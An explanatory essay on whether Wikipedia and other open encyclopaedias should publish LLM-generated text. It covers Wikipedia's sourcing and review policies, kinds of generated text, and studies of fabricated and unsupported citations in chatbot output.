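# Whether Wikipedia and other open encyclopaedias should publish automatically generated text

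## How Wikipedia is written, sourced and checked

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopaedia that volunteers write and almost anyone can edit. It opened in January 2001, and by December 2025 it held more than 66 million articles in 342 languages, about 7 million of them in English (Seets, Lieb and Smith, *Wikipedia at 25*, Pew Research Center, 2026). Since late 2022, its editors have been able to ask a large language model (LLM) to write an article. An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes new text in reply to a request; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. The draft takes seconds and often comes with footnotes. Editors, researchers and the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers and software, disagree about whether such text belongs in an encyclopaedia. Much of the disagreement concerns how ordinary articles are written and who looks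 at them afterwards.

### Writing and checking an article

The number of people who write Wikipedia depends on how they are counted. Seets and colleagues report more than 600,000 accounts with at least one edit in the previous 30 days, just under half of them on the English edition. The Foundation puts the number at nearly 250,000 volunteers, according to PPC Land's *Wikipedia turns 25 with eyes on AI survival and tech partnerships*. In 2024 the site received an average of 5.7 edits a second, or almost half a million a day. Bots, programs that edit under their own accounts, made nearly 40% of those edits.

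On most pages, an edit goes live as soon as the editor saves it, without prior approval. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, an edit is presumed to have consensus until someone disputes or reverts it. The software keeps every earlier version, so a bad edit is easy to undo but harder to notice. Editors follow articles through a watchlist, a personal list of pages whose recent changes the software shows them. A famous article may have thousands of watchers, while an obscure one may have none.

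On the English edition, a new article is readable at once, but the software hides it from search engines until a reviewer has passed it or 90 days have gone by, as developers explain in *Reviewed new articles not indexed on Google*, a 2026 ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's software tracker. Articles by trusted authors with a right called "autopatrolled" skip this step. The reviewers are administrators and other experienced volunteers with a special permission. According to Wikipedia's new pages patrol page, they can mark an article as reviewed, tag its faults, move it to a separate space for drafts or nominate it for deletion. The 90-day limit, after which search engines can index an article that nobody has reviewed, rested on an assumption that reviewers would reach every article in that time. At one point they could not, and an older request on Phabricator to lift the limit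 gave a backlog of 14,000 articles as the reason.

Newcomers can also send a draft to a queue called Articles for Creation, where a volunteer accepts or declines it before it is published, which is unusual for Wikipedia. Review can be slow. One reviewer told The Signpost (2018), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, about accepting drafts that had waited three months, though the wait had fallen to just under four weeks by the time of the interview. That was four years before ChatGPT, so reviewers' time was already scarce when generated drafts began to arrive.

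An editor who thinks an article should not exist can open a deletion discussion, which normally lasts a week. If the participants fail to agree, the article stays. In a short list of clear-cut cases, an administrator (a volunteer with the power to delete pages and block accounts) can remove the page without a discussion, which is called speedy deletion.

### The three core policies, applied to one sentence

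Three policies govern what an article may contain: verifiability, no original research and neutral point of view. Suppose an article includes this sentence:

> The United Nations exists to keep the peace, but 160 wars have broken out since its foundation.

Suppose also that the sentence has a footnote citing page 212 of a history of modern warfare. The sentence is adapted from an example in Wikipedia's no original research policy, but the footnote is invented.

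Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to find any statement that could be challenged in a published, reliable source. Reliable sources are, roughly, independent publications with a reputation for checking facts, which excludes most blogs and other Wikipedia articles. The editor who adds a statement must supply the citation, and the source must "directly support" the statement, meaning that it contains the information explicitly. Suppose an article says that there were 160 wars in a certain period and cites page 212 of a book. If the page gives 140, or counts only civil wars, this is a failed verification, meaning that the source exists but does not contain the statement, and editors may tag the sentence or remove it. If the book does not exist, the footnote is a fabricated citation. Readers cannot tell either case from a correct citation by looking at the Wikipedia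 page. That takes a claim-by-claim check, in which someone opens the cited source for every statement. The check can require a trip to a library, because the policy allows sources that exist only in print or behind a paywall.

The policy first places the burden of proof on the editor who adds material. Under its notes, however, once that editor has cited a source in good faith, anyone who removes the material must name a specific problem with it, such as that the source does not support the claim. Citing a source therefore shifts work from the writer to the checker, which was tolerable when finding a source also took the writer some effort.

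Even if page 212 confirms the 160 wars and the UN Charter confirms the aim of keeping the peace, the sentence still breaks the rule against original research. The word "but" implies that the UN has failed, a conclusion found in neither source. In the policy's example, changing "but" to "and" and adding "only" before the number makes the same facts suggest success. Editors call it synthesis when someone joins A from one source to B from another to suggest C, which no source has published. Each half of such a sentence can pass a check against its source, so a reviewer has to consider what the whole sentence implies.

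If a historian has published this argument about the UN, the article may report it, but only as that historian's opinion. The neutrality policy also requires the article to give competing views space in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. If most scholars credited the UN with preventing wars, a long passage on its failure would mislead readers even if every citation were accurate. To notice the imbalance, an editor has to know the literature, including the books that the article doesn't cite.

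### Who makes the rules

The Wikimedia Foundation says it "does not write or edit" Wikipedia. It has legal control of the site, and its board's decisions override any agreement among editors. Its staff develop the software with volunteers. The editors of each language edition set their own content rules independently, so editors of the English Wikipedia cannot set policy for the German or Cebuano one.

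Within an edition, a new rule usually starts as a proposal on a public page. For a large change, an editor opens a request for comment, a formal invitation to all editors to argue for or against it. An uninvolved editor then closes the discussion and states its result. According to Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions, the closer should weigh each argument by its strength under existing policy. The number of editors on each side matters but does not settle the result. If the closer decides by personal opinion, editors call it a "supervote". A small group cannot exempt its own articles from a rule that the wider community has accepted. Any rule can change later if new arguments or circumstances arise.

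Wikipedia therefore has no single position on generated text. In March 2026, editors of the English edition adopted a guideline that bars LLM-written article text, with two exceptions, but it applies only to that edition.

The division of authority between editors and the Foundation is less clear in practice than on paper. In early 2017 the English edition had tens of thousands of unreviewed new pages, and reviewers wanted a trial that would stop the newest accounts from publishing articles directly. The Foundation objected. According to the October issue of The Signpost (2018), the reviewers then realised they had the technical means to start the trial themselves and announced that they would, and the Foundation gave way and supplied research support. Its analysis after the six-month trial found no harm to editor retention and no significant loss of good new articles. This account comes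 from the editors, who won the dispute, but it suggests that the Foundation's formal authority gives it limited power over the volunteers whose unpaid reviewing it depends on.

### How an LLM produces text

In training, an LLM processes a huge body of text, and its internal settings shift until it predicts that text well. It then answers a request by repeatedly adding a likely next piece of text. It does not look facts up in a table of sourced entries. Facts that appear often in the training text, such as Einstein's birthday, usually come out right. For a fact that appears once or never, the model may have learned only what an answer of that kind looks like. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked one model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also showed mathematically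 that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has had only this first stage of training should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most of the tests developers use to compare models give that answer no more credit than a wrong one, so guessing tends to raise a model's score. Kalai and colleagues do not think such errors are inevitable, since a system can decline to answer. Encyclopaedias are still a hard case, because many of their articles cover subjects few people have written about, such as villages, beetles and minor politicians.

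In source-grounded generation, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, software first searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, and the model then writes from them and cites them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that searching only a fixed collection rules out invented web addresses. Failed verification, where the cited source does not support the claim, can still occur. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 LLMs that search the web and cite what they find. Among the leading companies' models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. (Another LLM did the grading, after calibration against human review, and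 stronger models have come out since.) This may be partly because a model can cite a document without having drawn on it. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the inner workings of one small model and found that its decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name occurred in the question and in the document. Citing a source without having drawn on it does not in itself breach Wikipedia's verifiability policy, which concerns whether the source supports the statement. A person who writes from memory and then finds a book that agrees has complied with it. But matching names is a poor test of support, and a citation chosen that way can easily be on topic without supporting the claim.

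### Bots need permission

Wikipedia has let software edit since 2002, when a bot began turning census tables into short articles on American towns. The English edition's bot policy, as worded in 2024, requires operators to apply for approval of each task and show that it is harmless, useful and backed by consensus. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of experienced volunteers, typically allows a short supervised trial before deciding. Operators remain responsible for everything their bots do and must repair any damage. Administrators may block an unapproved bot on sight.

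Two other provisions of the bot policy are relevant to automatically generated text. Unsupervised bots may not make changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling, because a programmer can seldom foresee every case in which an apparent mistake is right. Exceptions need either proof that there will be no false positives or the community's agreement to run the task unsupervised, as with bots that revert vandalism at an accepted error rate. Large-scale page creation also needs approval. Editors never defined "large-scale", though nobody opposed a suggestion of "anything more than 25 or 50" pages. Since 2022 nearly all mass-created articles have had to cite at least one independent source that plausibly covers the subject in depth.

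These rules bar most bots from changing even punctuation, so they would be unlikely to allow a program to write and publish whole articles unsupervised. But a person can ask a chatbot for a draft, paste it into Wikipedia and save it under their own name. The bot policy treats the use of tools that leave the decision to a human as assisted editing, which needs no approval unless the editor works at the speed or scale of a bot, so a single pasted article needs none.

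### The question in dispute

The dispute is about whether encyclopaedia articles should include text written by software and, if so, on what conditions. Those conditions might concern who checks each statement against its source before readers see it, who answers for the errors that remain, whether the article discloses how it was written, and whether a language edition with only a few editors may reasonably decide these questions differently from the English one. Whether editors may use AI at all is a separate and much easier question, since programs already revert vandalism and repair links on Wikipedia, and an editor who asks an LLM to suggest sources or point out gaps can still write every sentence alone.

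## What counts as automatically generated text

Generated text is article prose whose wording and content both come from software, whether a template program, a translation system or an LLM. The facts may come from a database or another article, but a passage still counts as generated if software turned them into prose without an editor first specifying what the passage should state.

Text written by people does not count as automatically generated just because a program published it. In Wikipedia's early years, for example, contributors used a bot to upload articles from the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, according to Wikipedia's *History of Wikipedia bots*. Similar imports from a century-old Bible dictionary drew complaints about bias and pedantic Victorian prose.

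The kinds of generated text differ in where the content comes from and who, or what, chose the words.

| Kind | Source of the content | Who or what chose the words |
|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text generation | A database | A programmer, once for all the articles |
| Machine translation | An article in another language | A translation program or an LLM |
| Summary | The existing article | An LLM |
| Source-grounded generation | Documents retrieved for the task | An LLM |
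| Free drafting | Whatever the LLM retained from training | An LLM |

### Census tables turned into articles

Data-to-text generation turns database entries into sentences by fixed templates or grammar rules. Wikipedia's best-known early example is Rambot, the bot that wrote up American towns in October 2002. Its operator was Derek Ramsey, a computer science student, according to a history of Wikipedia on the website Logic Museum. In simplified form, a census template reads:

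> In 2000 the [type of place] had [population] people, [households] households and [families] families.

Rambot began with Autaugaville, Alabama. With the census figures in Wikipedia's *Autaugaville, Alabama*, the template produces:

> In 2000 the town had 820 people, 316 households and 219 families.

The program can also do arithmetic. Dividing 820 people by 316 households gives an average household of 2.59, another figure in the article.

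Rambot created about 30,000 articles at a rate of thousands a day. According to Wikipedia's history of bots, one error in its data corrupted around 2,000 of them. This is the typical risk of data-to-text generation, since a single mistake in the table or template spreads to every article that uses it. But because such mistakes follow a pattern, an editor who understands one faulty article can find the others and have a program repair them. A reviewer can also inspect the template and the data instead of reading 30,000 pages.

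Most complaints about these articles concerned their value. The journalist Stephen Harrison reported in Slate in January 2023 that users described Rambot's pages as mere "stubs" in robotic prose. In 2008 another bot wrote some 15,000 articles on asteroids from a NASA database. Editors later replaced them with a list, because an outdated copy of NASA's website adds little to an encyclopaedia. Rambot's town articles survived, and later bots worked on a larger scale. One of them, Lsjbot, had written about 454,000 Swedish articles by 2013.

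A template also determines what an article covers. Geiger (2011), in *Critical Point of View*, pointed out that even bots that import census data reflect assumptions about how to build an encyclopaedia. A later copy of the Autaugaville article has four paragraphs of census statistics and one sentence on schools. It omits the cotton mill whose owner enlarged the town by building housing for its workers, because the census does not record such information.

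### Translations and summaries

Machine translation takes its content from articles that people wrote for another language edition. The translated article keeps their mistakes and footnotes, and the program may add errors of its own, such as a lost "not" or a wrong technical term. A reviewer has to read both languages to find these errors, and may need a third to check the footnotes, since an article in one language often cites books in another. This is a serious obstacle for the small editions that volunteers and translation projects most want to fill.

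A summary of an existing article is easier to check, because the text it should agree with is on the same page. Summaries range from a one-line description under a title to a simplified introduction. The Wikimedia Foundation tested simplified introductions in June 2025 and halted the test within the month after editors objected. The likely errors are omission and overstatement. For example, a summary might leave out a criticism that took up a third of the article, or change "may increase the risk" to "increases the risk". A faithful summary also repeats any errors in the article.

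### Drafts by an LLM

In free drafting, someone asks a chatbot for an article and the model writes from whatever it retained from training. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it could only write this way. That December, the Wikipedia editor JPxG tested it in *LLM demonstration* and warned others not to publish the articles it wrote on request, because it could not search the web or examine a source. Andrew Lih, an editor since 2003, had it draft an article on "weaponized incompetence". He told Slate that the overview was decent. However, the citations to Forbes, the Guardian and Psychology Today were fabricated, and their web addresses led nowhere.

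Failed verification is the more common fault in source-grounded generation, as in the tests by Onweller and colleagues. The choice of documents also matters. *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025) reviewed 51 studies of systems that generate material for Wikipedia and found that the most common source was Wikipedia itself. This is harmless for links and categories, but it is a defect in new prose even when every statement is true, because Wikipedia does not accept its own articles as sources.

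Many chatbots now search before they answer, at least some of the time. A request can therefore produce a draft based on retrieved sources, one based on the model's memory, or a mixture, and the finished prose looks much the same in each case. A reviewer who doesn't know how a draft was produced has to assume that any sentence may have come from the model's memory.

These differences are a reason to judge each kind of generated text separately. An edition could approve a census bot after inspecting one template and its data, but still refuse free drafts, in which each sentence can contain a different error. It could also accept translations only from editors who read both languages.

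### Help that adds no content

Software can correct spelling, find sources, list gaps or criticise a draft while a person writes the sentences. To tell such help from generated text, editors can check whether software composed any of the published prose.

The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* describes SIDE, a neural network whose developers trained it on the references in Wikipedia's best articles to help improve the citations in others. An editor may replace a footnote or delete a claim after checking one of SIDE's warnings, but this does not count as automatically generated text because SIDE writes no prose.

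Thomas (2023), in *Wikipedia and Large Language Models*, recommends LLMs for proofreading, for outlining possible articles and for producing wikitext, the markup that Wikipedia uses for tables, links and layout. Proofreading and producing markup are plainly assistance. Outlining is less clear, because an outline influences what the article covers. If an editor researches and writes every sentence under the suggested headings, the result is not generated text, though the topics may still come from the model. If the outline omits the main controversy about a subject, a careful editor may omit it too.

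AI assistance can also be wrong. In 2025 Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, tried ChatGPT as a reviewer of a draft and thought its comments could help the writer. Other editors replied that the comments were full of mistakes. For example, ChatGPT had recommended citing press releases, which Wikipedia does not regard as independent sources. Such advice wastes a newcomer's time, but it affects what readers see only if an editor acts on it, whereas a false sentence in a generated draft will reach readers unless an editor catches it.

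### Hard cases

A paragraph that an editor writes and a writing assistant then improves is not generated text. Software may have chosen most of the final words, but the editor set down the statements. The same is true if an editor writes in Spanish and a program translates the paragraph into English. This holds only if the software preserves the editor's statements. If the assistant changes "may have caused" to "caused", the new sentence contains a claim that the editor never wrote, so that sentence is generated. Readers can detect the change only by comparing the two versions. The English edition's guideline of March 2026 is stricter than this definition, because it allows editors to use an LLM to copyedit their own writing but not to rewrite an article's content.

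When an LLM turns a human outline into prose, the result usually is generated text, because an outline contains less than the article made from it. Take these notes on Autaugaville: "cotton mill opened 1849; fire 1853; rebuilt quickly". An LLM might write:

> The town prospered after its cotton mill opened in 1849, until a devastating fire in 1853 forced residents to start again.

The notes don't mention prosperity, and "until" implies that the fire ended it. The model has added two claims while appearing only to join three facts. If the outline contains every statement and its source, and the prose adds nothing, the case is the same as that of the rewritten paragraph. Few people who have written an outline that full would save much time by having a model turn it into prose.

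A harder example is an LLM draft in which an editor has checked every claim against a source and changed half the words, but this is still generated text. The number of changed words is a poor measure, since an editor can replace half the words with synonyms without changing the content. The selection of facts also came from the model, and checking each claim will not reveal what was left out.

"Generated" describes where a text came from and does not by itself make the text bad. If an editor has honestly checked a generated draft, it meets the verifiability policy as well as a human draft would, and better than the many human articles that nobody has checked. An editor who knows the literature can also judge whether the draft is neutral. If that editor then reconsiders what the article should cover, and restructures and rewrites it accordingly, it eventually becomes a human article that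 began as a generated draft, though no fixed percentage of rewritten text marks the change.

### "Artwork title"

The Wikipedia article "Artwork title", about the names of works of art, began as ChatGPT output. Richard Knipel, a longtime editor, lightly edited the output and published it on 6 December 2022. In the note saved with that version, he wrote "draft via ChatGPT, will extensively modify!" On the article's discussion page, he wrote that he believed it was the first article begun this way by someone open about it.

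Knipel told Slate that the model overgeneralised and wrote too confidently. One of its sentences called a title, whether descriptive or abstract, "a crucial element of the artistic process". He toned the draft down, and he and others expanded it and added sources. Another editor still put an orange notice at the top, warning that the page might contain original research. The objection was that Knipel had worked in reverse, starting from unsourced text and looking for sources to support it. Knipel replied that Wikipedia had always begun with imperfect information and corrected it, and that he didn't believe in "original sin".

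Knipel has the better argument on verifiability, since the policy lets a writer find the source afterwards. But his critic has a point that a writer who searches for a source to support a given sentence will tend to find one, especially if the sentence is vague, and may never see the sources that disagree. Reading first makes the writer more likely to learn that a question is in dispute.

The first version of "Artwork title" was generated text, since light editing did not change where the content came from. The current article as a whole is no longer generated text. It has two dozen footnotes, discusses Pliny, Duchamp and Derrida, and does not include the sentence about the artistic process. Any sentences that survive from December 2022 still count as generated, though editors have had years to check them.

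### Attribution and disclosure

Attribution means naming whoever or whatever wrote a text. Disclosure is broader and means telling people that software was involved, and how. The article "Artwork title" has both, since an editor disclosed the ChatGPT draft in the edit summary and a note at the foot of the article still credits ChatGPT.

Wikipedia's older arrangements were designed for programs that edited under their own accounts. The account attributes the edits to the program, but this label does not always lead editors to check them. When Geiger described the system in 2011, registering an account as a bot removed its edits from the lists of recent changes, so editors did not review them. This made sense for bots whose task the community had already examined, but it would be a poor way to treat a free-form draft.

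This arrangement does not cover text that a person pastes in. According to Reeves and Simperl, who wrote before the March 2026 guideline, Wikipedia required attribution to AI only when the process was fully automated, with no human oversight. They point out that text can be almost entirely generated and still carry no sign of it. Their example is a system by Agarwal and Mamidi that wrote Hindi articles about scientists by filling template sentences with facts from Wikidata, Wikimedia's shared database. An anonymous account posted the articles to Wikipedia, although a person had contributed little to the text. Reeves and Simperl expect LLMs to make such cases more common. They propose a message on the article's talk page, where editors discuss it, stating how much AI contributed and how.

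Such a notice would help an editor who is about to check the article, but it would help less with the people who cause most concern, because it depends on their honesty. In February 2023 an editor described in The Signpost how they had been finding undisclosed ChatGPT articles. The signs included a last paragraph that opened with "in conclusion", constant repetition of the article's title, and sentences of uniform length. The editor listed only near-certain cases, was sure of having missed many, and expected better prompts to make the text harder to detect. If only careful contributors disclose, the labelled articles may well be the safer ones, and readers can infer very little from a missing label.

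A notice about a whole page also goes out of date as people edit the page. Wikipedia's version history is more exact, since editors can use it to trace a sentence to the change that added it. An editor can use the edit summary to identify generated passages, and that record remains for as long as the page exists, but few casual readers are likely to look at it.

Even readers who see a label may not become more careful. In 2023 The Signpost reported on an experiment that compared the opening sections of four Wikipedia articles with ChatGPT's texts on the same subjects. Participants rated both as about equally credible, regardless of how the researchers presented them, and found ChatGPT's versions clearer and more engaging. The subjects were the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the United States Senate. Chatbots have plenty of training text on these, so the participants may have been right.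 But the experiment gives no reason to expect a label to make readers check the footnotes of an article on an obscure politician.

Disclosure is therefore most useful to reviewers, who need more detail than a statement that "AI was used". When Lih experiments with ChatGPT, he puts the first version in his sandbox, a drafting space outside the encyclopaedia, marks the edit with the hashtag #ChatGPT and records the exact instruction he gave. A reviewer can then see what the model supplied and what Lih changed. Listing any documents the model was given would also help reviewers decide whether to look first for fabricated citations or for failed verification.

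### Copyright

Copyright seldom prevents the publication of LLM text, at least in the United States, where a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. Text that an LLM wrote alone therefore has no copyright owner there, and the note on "Artwork title" describes ChatGPT's contribution as public domain. Other countries' laws differ. Translations and summaries of Wikipedia articles must credit the people who wrote the originals, because Wikipedia's licence requires this of anyone who adapts an article. The greater risk is that a model reproduces somebody else's protected prose, and Thomas lists both plagiarism and copyright violation among the hazards of LLMs. Reeves and Simperl describe earlier systems whose output editors removed because it included sentences copied from copyrighted sources. LLMs paraphrase more freely, so copying is rarer but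 harder to spot, since the editor who pastes the draft may never have seen the original.

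## Whether generated text is supported by its sources

The main argument against publishing generated text concerns its footnotes. It applies even to a well-written draft in which every fact happens to be true, and it runs as follows:

1. An encyclopaedia may state only what a cited source supports.
2. Generated text often states more than the sources it cites.
3. These failures look sound on a quick reading.
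4. So nobody should publish generated text without a claim-by-claim check.

This conclusion does not support a ban, because an editor may still publish a draft after opening every source and finding every statement there. An argument for excluding generated text altogether needs a further premise, for example that people who paste in chatbot drafts seldom check them this way, or that checking takes longer than writing the article.

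The first premise is Wikipedia's verifiability policy without its exceptions. In *Citation Needed*, Redi, Morgan and colleagues (2019) reviewed the sourcing rules of the English, French and Italian editions and asked editors when a sentence needs no citation. Their list of exceptions includes common knowledge, the plot of a film in the article about it, and a fact in the introduction that is cited later in the article.

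Articles often break the rule. Almost all of them contain some unverified claims, according to Redi and colleagues, and Sáez Trumper (2026) of the Wikimedia Foundation reports that by September 2025 more than 550,000 English articles had at least one "citation needed" tag. Editors add the tag because they regard a missing source as a fault that someone should repair, so frequent violations don't excuse generated text from the rule. Readers who see the tag also know to be careful, but they get no such warning from a footnote whose source doesn't support the claim.

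### Three ways for a citation to fail

Fabricated citations, like those ChatGPT gave Andrew Lih in 2022, are the easiest failure to catch, because a search for the title finds nothing. How often they occur depends heavily on the set-up. *GhostCite* (2026) extracted 331,809 references from LLM answers and found that just over half were invalid. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) asked chatbots medical questions from 20 published reviews and found 7,676 citations that matched a real study and only 23 that led to no real publication. About 3% of the matched citations had a wrong author, year or similar detail. Live search probably explains much of the difference between the two papers' results.

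Failed verification, where a cited source exists but does not support the text, is harder to spot. In *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, an article for a Taiwanese news site, 林 (2026) describes a case that Wikipedia's volunteers found in the entry on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. AI-written paragraphs cited a German and a French publication that were real but off topic, and the French one was about a different species. Both references would have looked respectable to a reviewer who reads only English.

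Other cases are less blatant. In *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, on Wikimedia Phabricator, a Wikimedia Foundation researcher gives the example of a claim that future missions "may use radiation-resistant fungi-derived paints" on spacecraft walls. The cited article discusses such paints in connection with space travel but does not mention future missions. The researcher did not record whether a person or an LLM wrote the claim.

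The third failure is a true statement tied to the wrong source. Suppose an article on Autaugaville cites a history of the town's cotton mill for its population, and the census for the mill's opening date. Both facts are right and both sources are about the town, but neither source contains the fact it is cited for. This is also a failed verification under the policy, but the repair is different because the editor should keep the sentences and swap the footnotes.

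Chatbots that search the web often attach the wrong source to a claim. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of claims were supported by a page cited elsewhere in the same answer. In ChatGPT's answers, these claims scored almost as high for accuracy as correctly cited ones (3.35 against 3.47). An editor who opens only the attached source cannot tell such a claim from an invented one. To find out, the editor has to search the article's other sources, and perhaps a library.

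Part of the explanation may be that a model can cite a document without having drawn on it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) describes an experiment by Wallat and colleagues in which up to 57% of one openly available model's citations were of this kind. An editor can make up for this by reading the source before saving the page.

### Wiki Education's review of 178 articles

Most of the direct evidence for the second premise comes from Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a January 2026 review. Wiki Education runs programmes in which students and academics edit Wikipedia, and brings in about 19% of the English edition's new active editors.

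In the first half of 2025, two Wiki Education staff kept finding article text with typical marks of chatbot output, such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. Sage Ross, the chief technology officer, then used Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text, to check all 3,078 new articles that participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, or just under 6%, none of which dated from before ChatGPT's launch. About half the staff spent a month that summer reading the 178 articles against their sources.

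They expected to find invented references, but only 7% of the 178 flagged articles, about a dozen, had any. The others cited real and relevant sources. More than two thirds of the articles still failed verification, because they included plausible sentences with information that was not in the cited sources. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

The staff moved recent work back to sandboxes, cut some articles down to stubs and proposed others for deletion. Other editors then cancelled several of the deletion proposals, including some for articles whose content the staff considered entirely made up. This disagreement suggests that the faults were not obvious from reading the articles, though the editors may have had other reasons for cancelling the proposals.

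Wiki Education's experience also directly supports the third premise. Most of the edits its staff reverted had seemed acceptable "with a cursory review", and the problems appeared only when someone opened the sources. Many university instructors found the same when they tried to verify work that students swore they had written themselves. Volunteers outside the programme have changed their methods accordingly. 林 reports that members of WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of editors who look for generated text, used to search mainly for stock phrases and now also check edit histories and whether each citation supports its claim.

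Human mistakes can look sound too. In a thread about the review on the programmers' forum Hacker News (ColinWright, 2026, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*), a commenter described a claim that an American missile-defence project would use tungsten interceptors. A new editor added it to Wikipedia without a source in February 2012, and it stayed until October 2025. Even so, editors used to learn something from the prose. Ross said in September 2026 that they had judged newcomers partly by whether their writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject. With a chatbot, someone who knows nothing about the subject can produce an equally fluent paragraph.

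### Whether newer models have fixed the problem

The 178 articles date from late 2022 to mid-2025, and LLMs have improved a great deal since then. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), an update from July, reports that text flagged by Pangram is still very likely to fail verification. By then the organisation was alerting participants whose text Pangram flagged, and the flagged share had fallen from a peak in spring 2025 to just above 10%. The update has no new count of failures, so it cannot show whether flagged text now fails less often. Participants could keep flagged text on Wikipedia if they confirmed every claim by quoting the passage they had summarised, but Wiki Education does not say how many did so.

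At a panel that September, Ross said current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that AI "usually completely breaks down" when linking a particular claim to a particular source. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, said he had found, "without exception", that flagged text failed in some way. Both remarks appear in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026). Wunsch's standard is demanding, since a long human article would probably fail in some way too. Ross's remark is more informative, because he did not need to concede that the facts were usually right.

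*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) reports a November 2026 test in which six AI systems were given a set of papers and asked how far earlier work had answered a research question. The systems claimed 38 times that a supplied paper was a near match for the question, and independent checks rejected 26 of those claims, or 68%. The sample is small, so the uncertainty range is wide, from 38% to 100%. Poor searching cannot explain the errors, because the systems already had the right papers. They overstated what the papers covered, and on Wikipedia such claims would fail verification.

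When the same systems checked the claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. Of the 14 remaining claims, 5 (36%) would still be wrong, compared with 68% before the check. An automatic check therefore looks worthwhile, but an editor could not rely on it alone.

If Ross is right about accuracy, an unsupported sentence in a draft from 2026 is much more likely to be true than one from 2022. The footnote may then matter little for a sentence about Canada, because a reader can confirm the fact in a minute, but for a sentence about a beetle that three entomologists have studied, the cited source may be the only practical way to check. Wiki Education similarly points out that once a claim fails verification, nobody can tell from the article and its source whether it is true. The editor has to research it from scratch or delete it, and deleting it may remove a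 correct fact.

### How often human text fails

Commenters on Hacker News asked what the failure rate was for human-written articles. One called failed verification a "rampant problem" that Wikipedia had always had, and suggested that contributors write what they know and then look for the minimum number of plausible citations. Earlier research partly supports this. Redi and colleagues cite studies in which editors often added citations to existing statements relatively late in an article's life, mainly to protect text that others might remove.

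In a documented case from the thread, Wikipedia's article on Eugen Rochko, who founded the social network Mastodon, described the hosts of a podcast as being "from GitHub" and cited an episode that did not support this. An editor added the error on 7 November 2022, about three weeks before ChatGPT came out. Scholarly journals also contain citation errors, and *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) lists studies of them going back to 1997.

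The best available figure for Wikipedia comes from *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025), a study of 1,485 English biographies. The researchers used an LLM, GPT-4o-mini, to split each sentence into single claims. For instance, "She was born in Lyon in 1950 and studied law" would become separate claims about the place, the year and the degree. The model checked claims in an article's lead, or introduction, against the rest of the article. It checked claims in the body against the cited source, if that source was a web page anyone could open. It picked up to three sentences as evidence and scored each claim from −1 (fully refuted) to 1 (fully supported). The researchers counted any claim with a score of 0 or less as unsupported.

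The dataset has nearly 50,000 lead claims and 100,000 body claims. The article itself did not support 19.3% of lead claims, and the cited sources did not support 26.5% of body claims. In the version Walden and colleagues published in July 2026, these shares are about 22% and 30%. The articles come from a dataset compiled in 2025, so some of the text could be generated, but people presumably wrote nearly all of it.

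Only the figure for the body of the article is relevant to failed verification. Introductions on Wikipedia often have no footnotes, and many of the unsupported claims in them were dates and places of birth that appeared nowhere else in the article.

The 26.5% includes some claims that an editor would accept. Walden and colleagues could not check books or paywalled articles, which many biographies use extensively. Editors also often put one footnote at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it, or group several together, so it can be unclear which source belongs to which claim. GPT-4o-mini was told not to treat any part of a claim as common knowledge, so if the claim was that an English chef had poor eyesight, the source also had to show that she was English and a chef. However, the researchers left out sentences without a footnote, which they suspect have less support, and this biases the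 figure in the other direction.

People also find these judgements difficult. Three of the researchers first rated 160 claims by hand, with two rating each claim. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

Although a quarter of claims lack support, many of those are probably true. For comparison, *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* estimates that at least 3.3% of facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. That figure measures inconsistency rather than lack of support, and it misses false claims that nothing else on Wikipedia contradicts.

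### Why nobody can subtract one figure from the other

Wiki Education's two thirds and the 26.5% for human biographies come from studies that measured different things, so the gap of about 40 percentage points does not show how much difference chatbots make. The Foundation researcher's check on Phabricator, which covered sentences that very new accounts had added in December 2025, measured something different again.

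| Source | Text | Checker | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki Education | 178 new articles that a detector flagged | Staff | Article | More than two thirds failed |
| Walden and colleagues | 1,485 biographies | GPT-4o-mini | Part of a sentence | 26.5% of body claims unsupported |
| Wikimedia Phabricator | 51 sentences from accounts with under 10 edits | A researcher | Sentence | About 25% unsupported, 25% partly supported |

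The unit alone can change the result completely. Wiki Education does not say how many bad sentences made an article fail. If one was enough, and if 5% of claims fail independently of each other, then 68% of articles with 22 cited claims would contain at least one failure:

> 1 − 0.95²² ≈ 0.68

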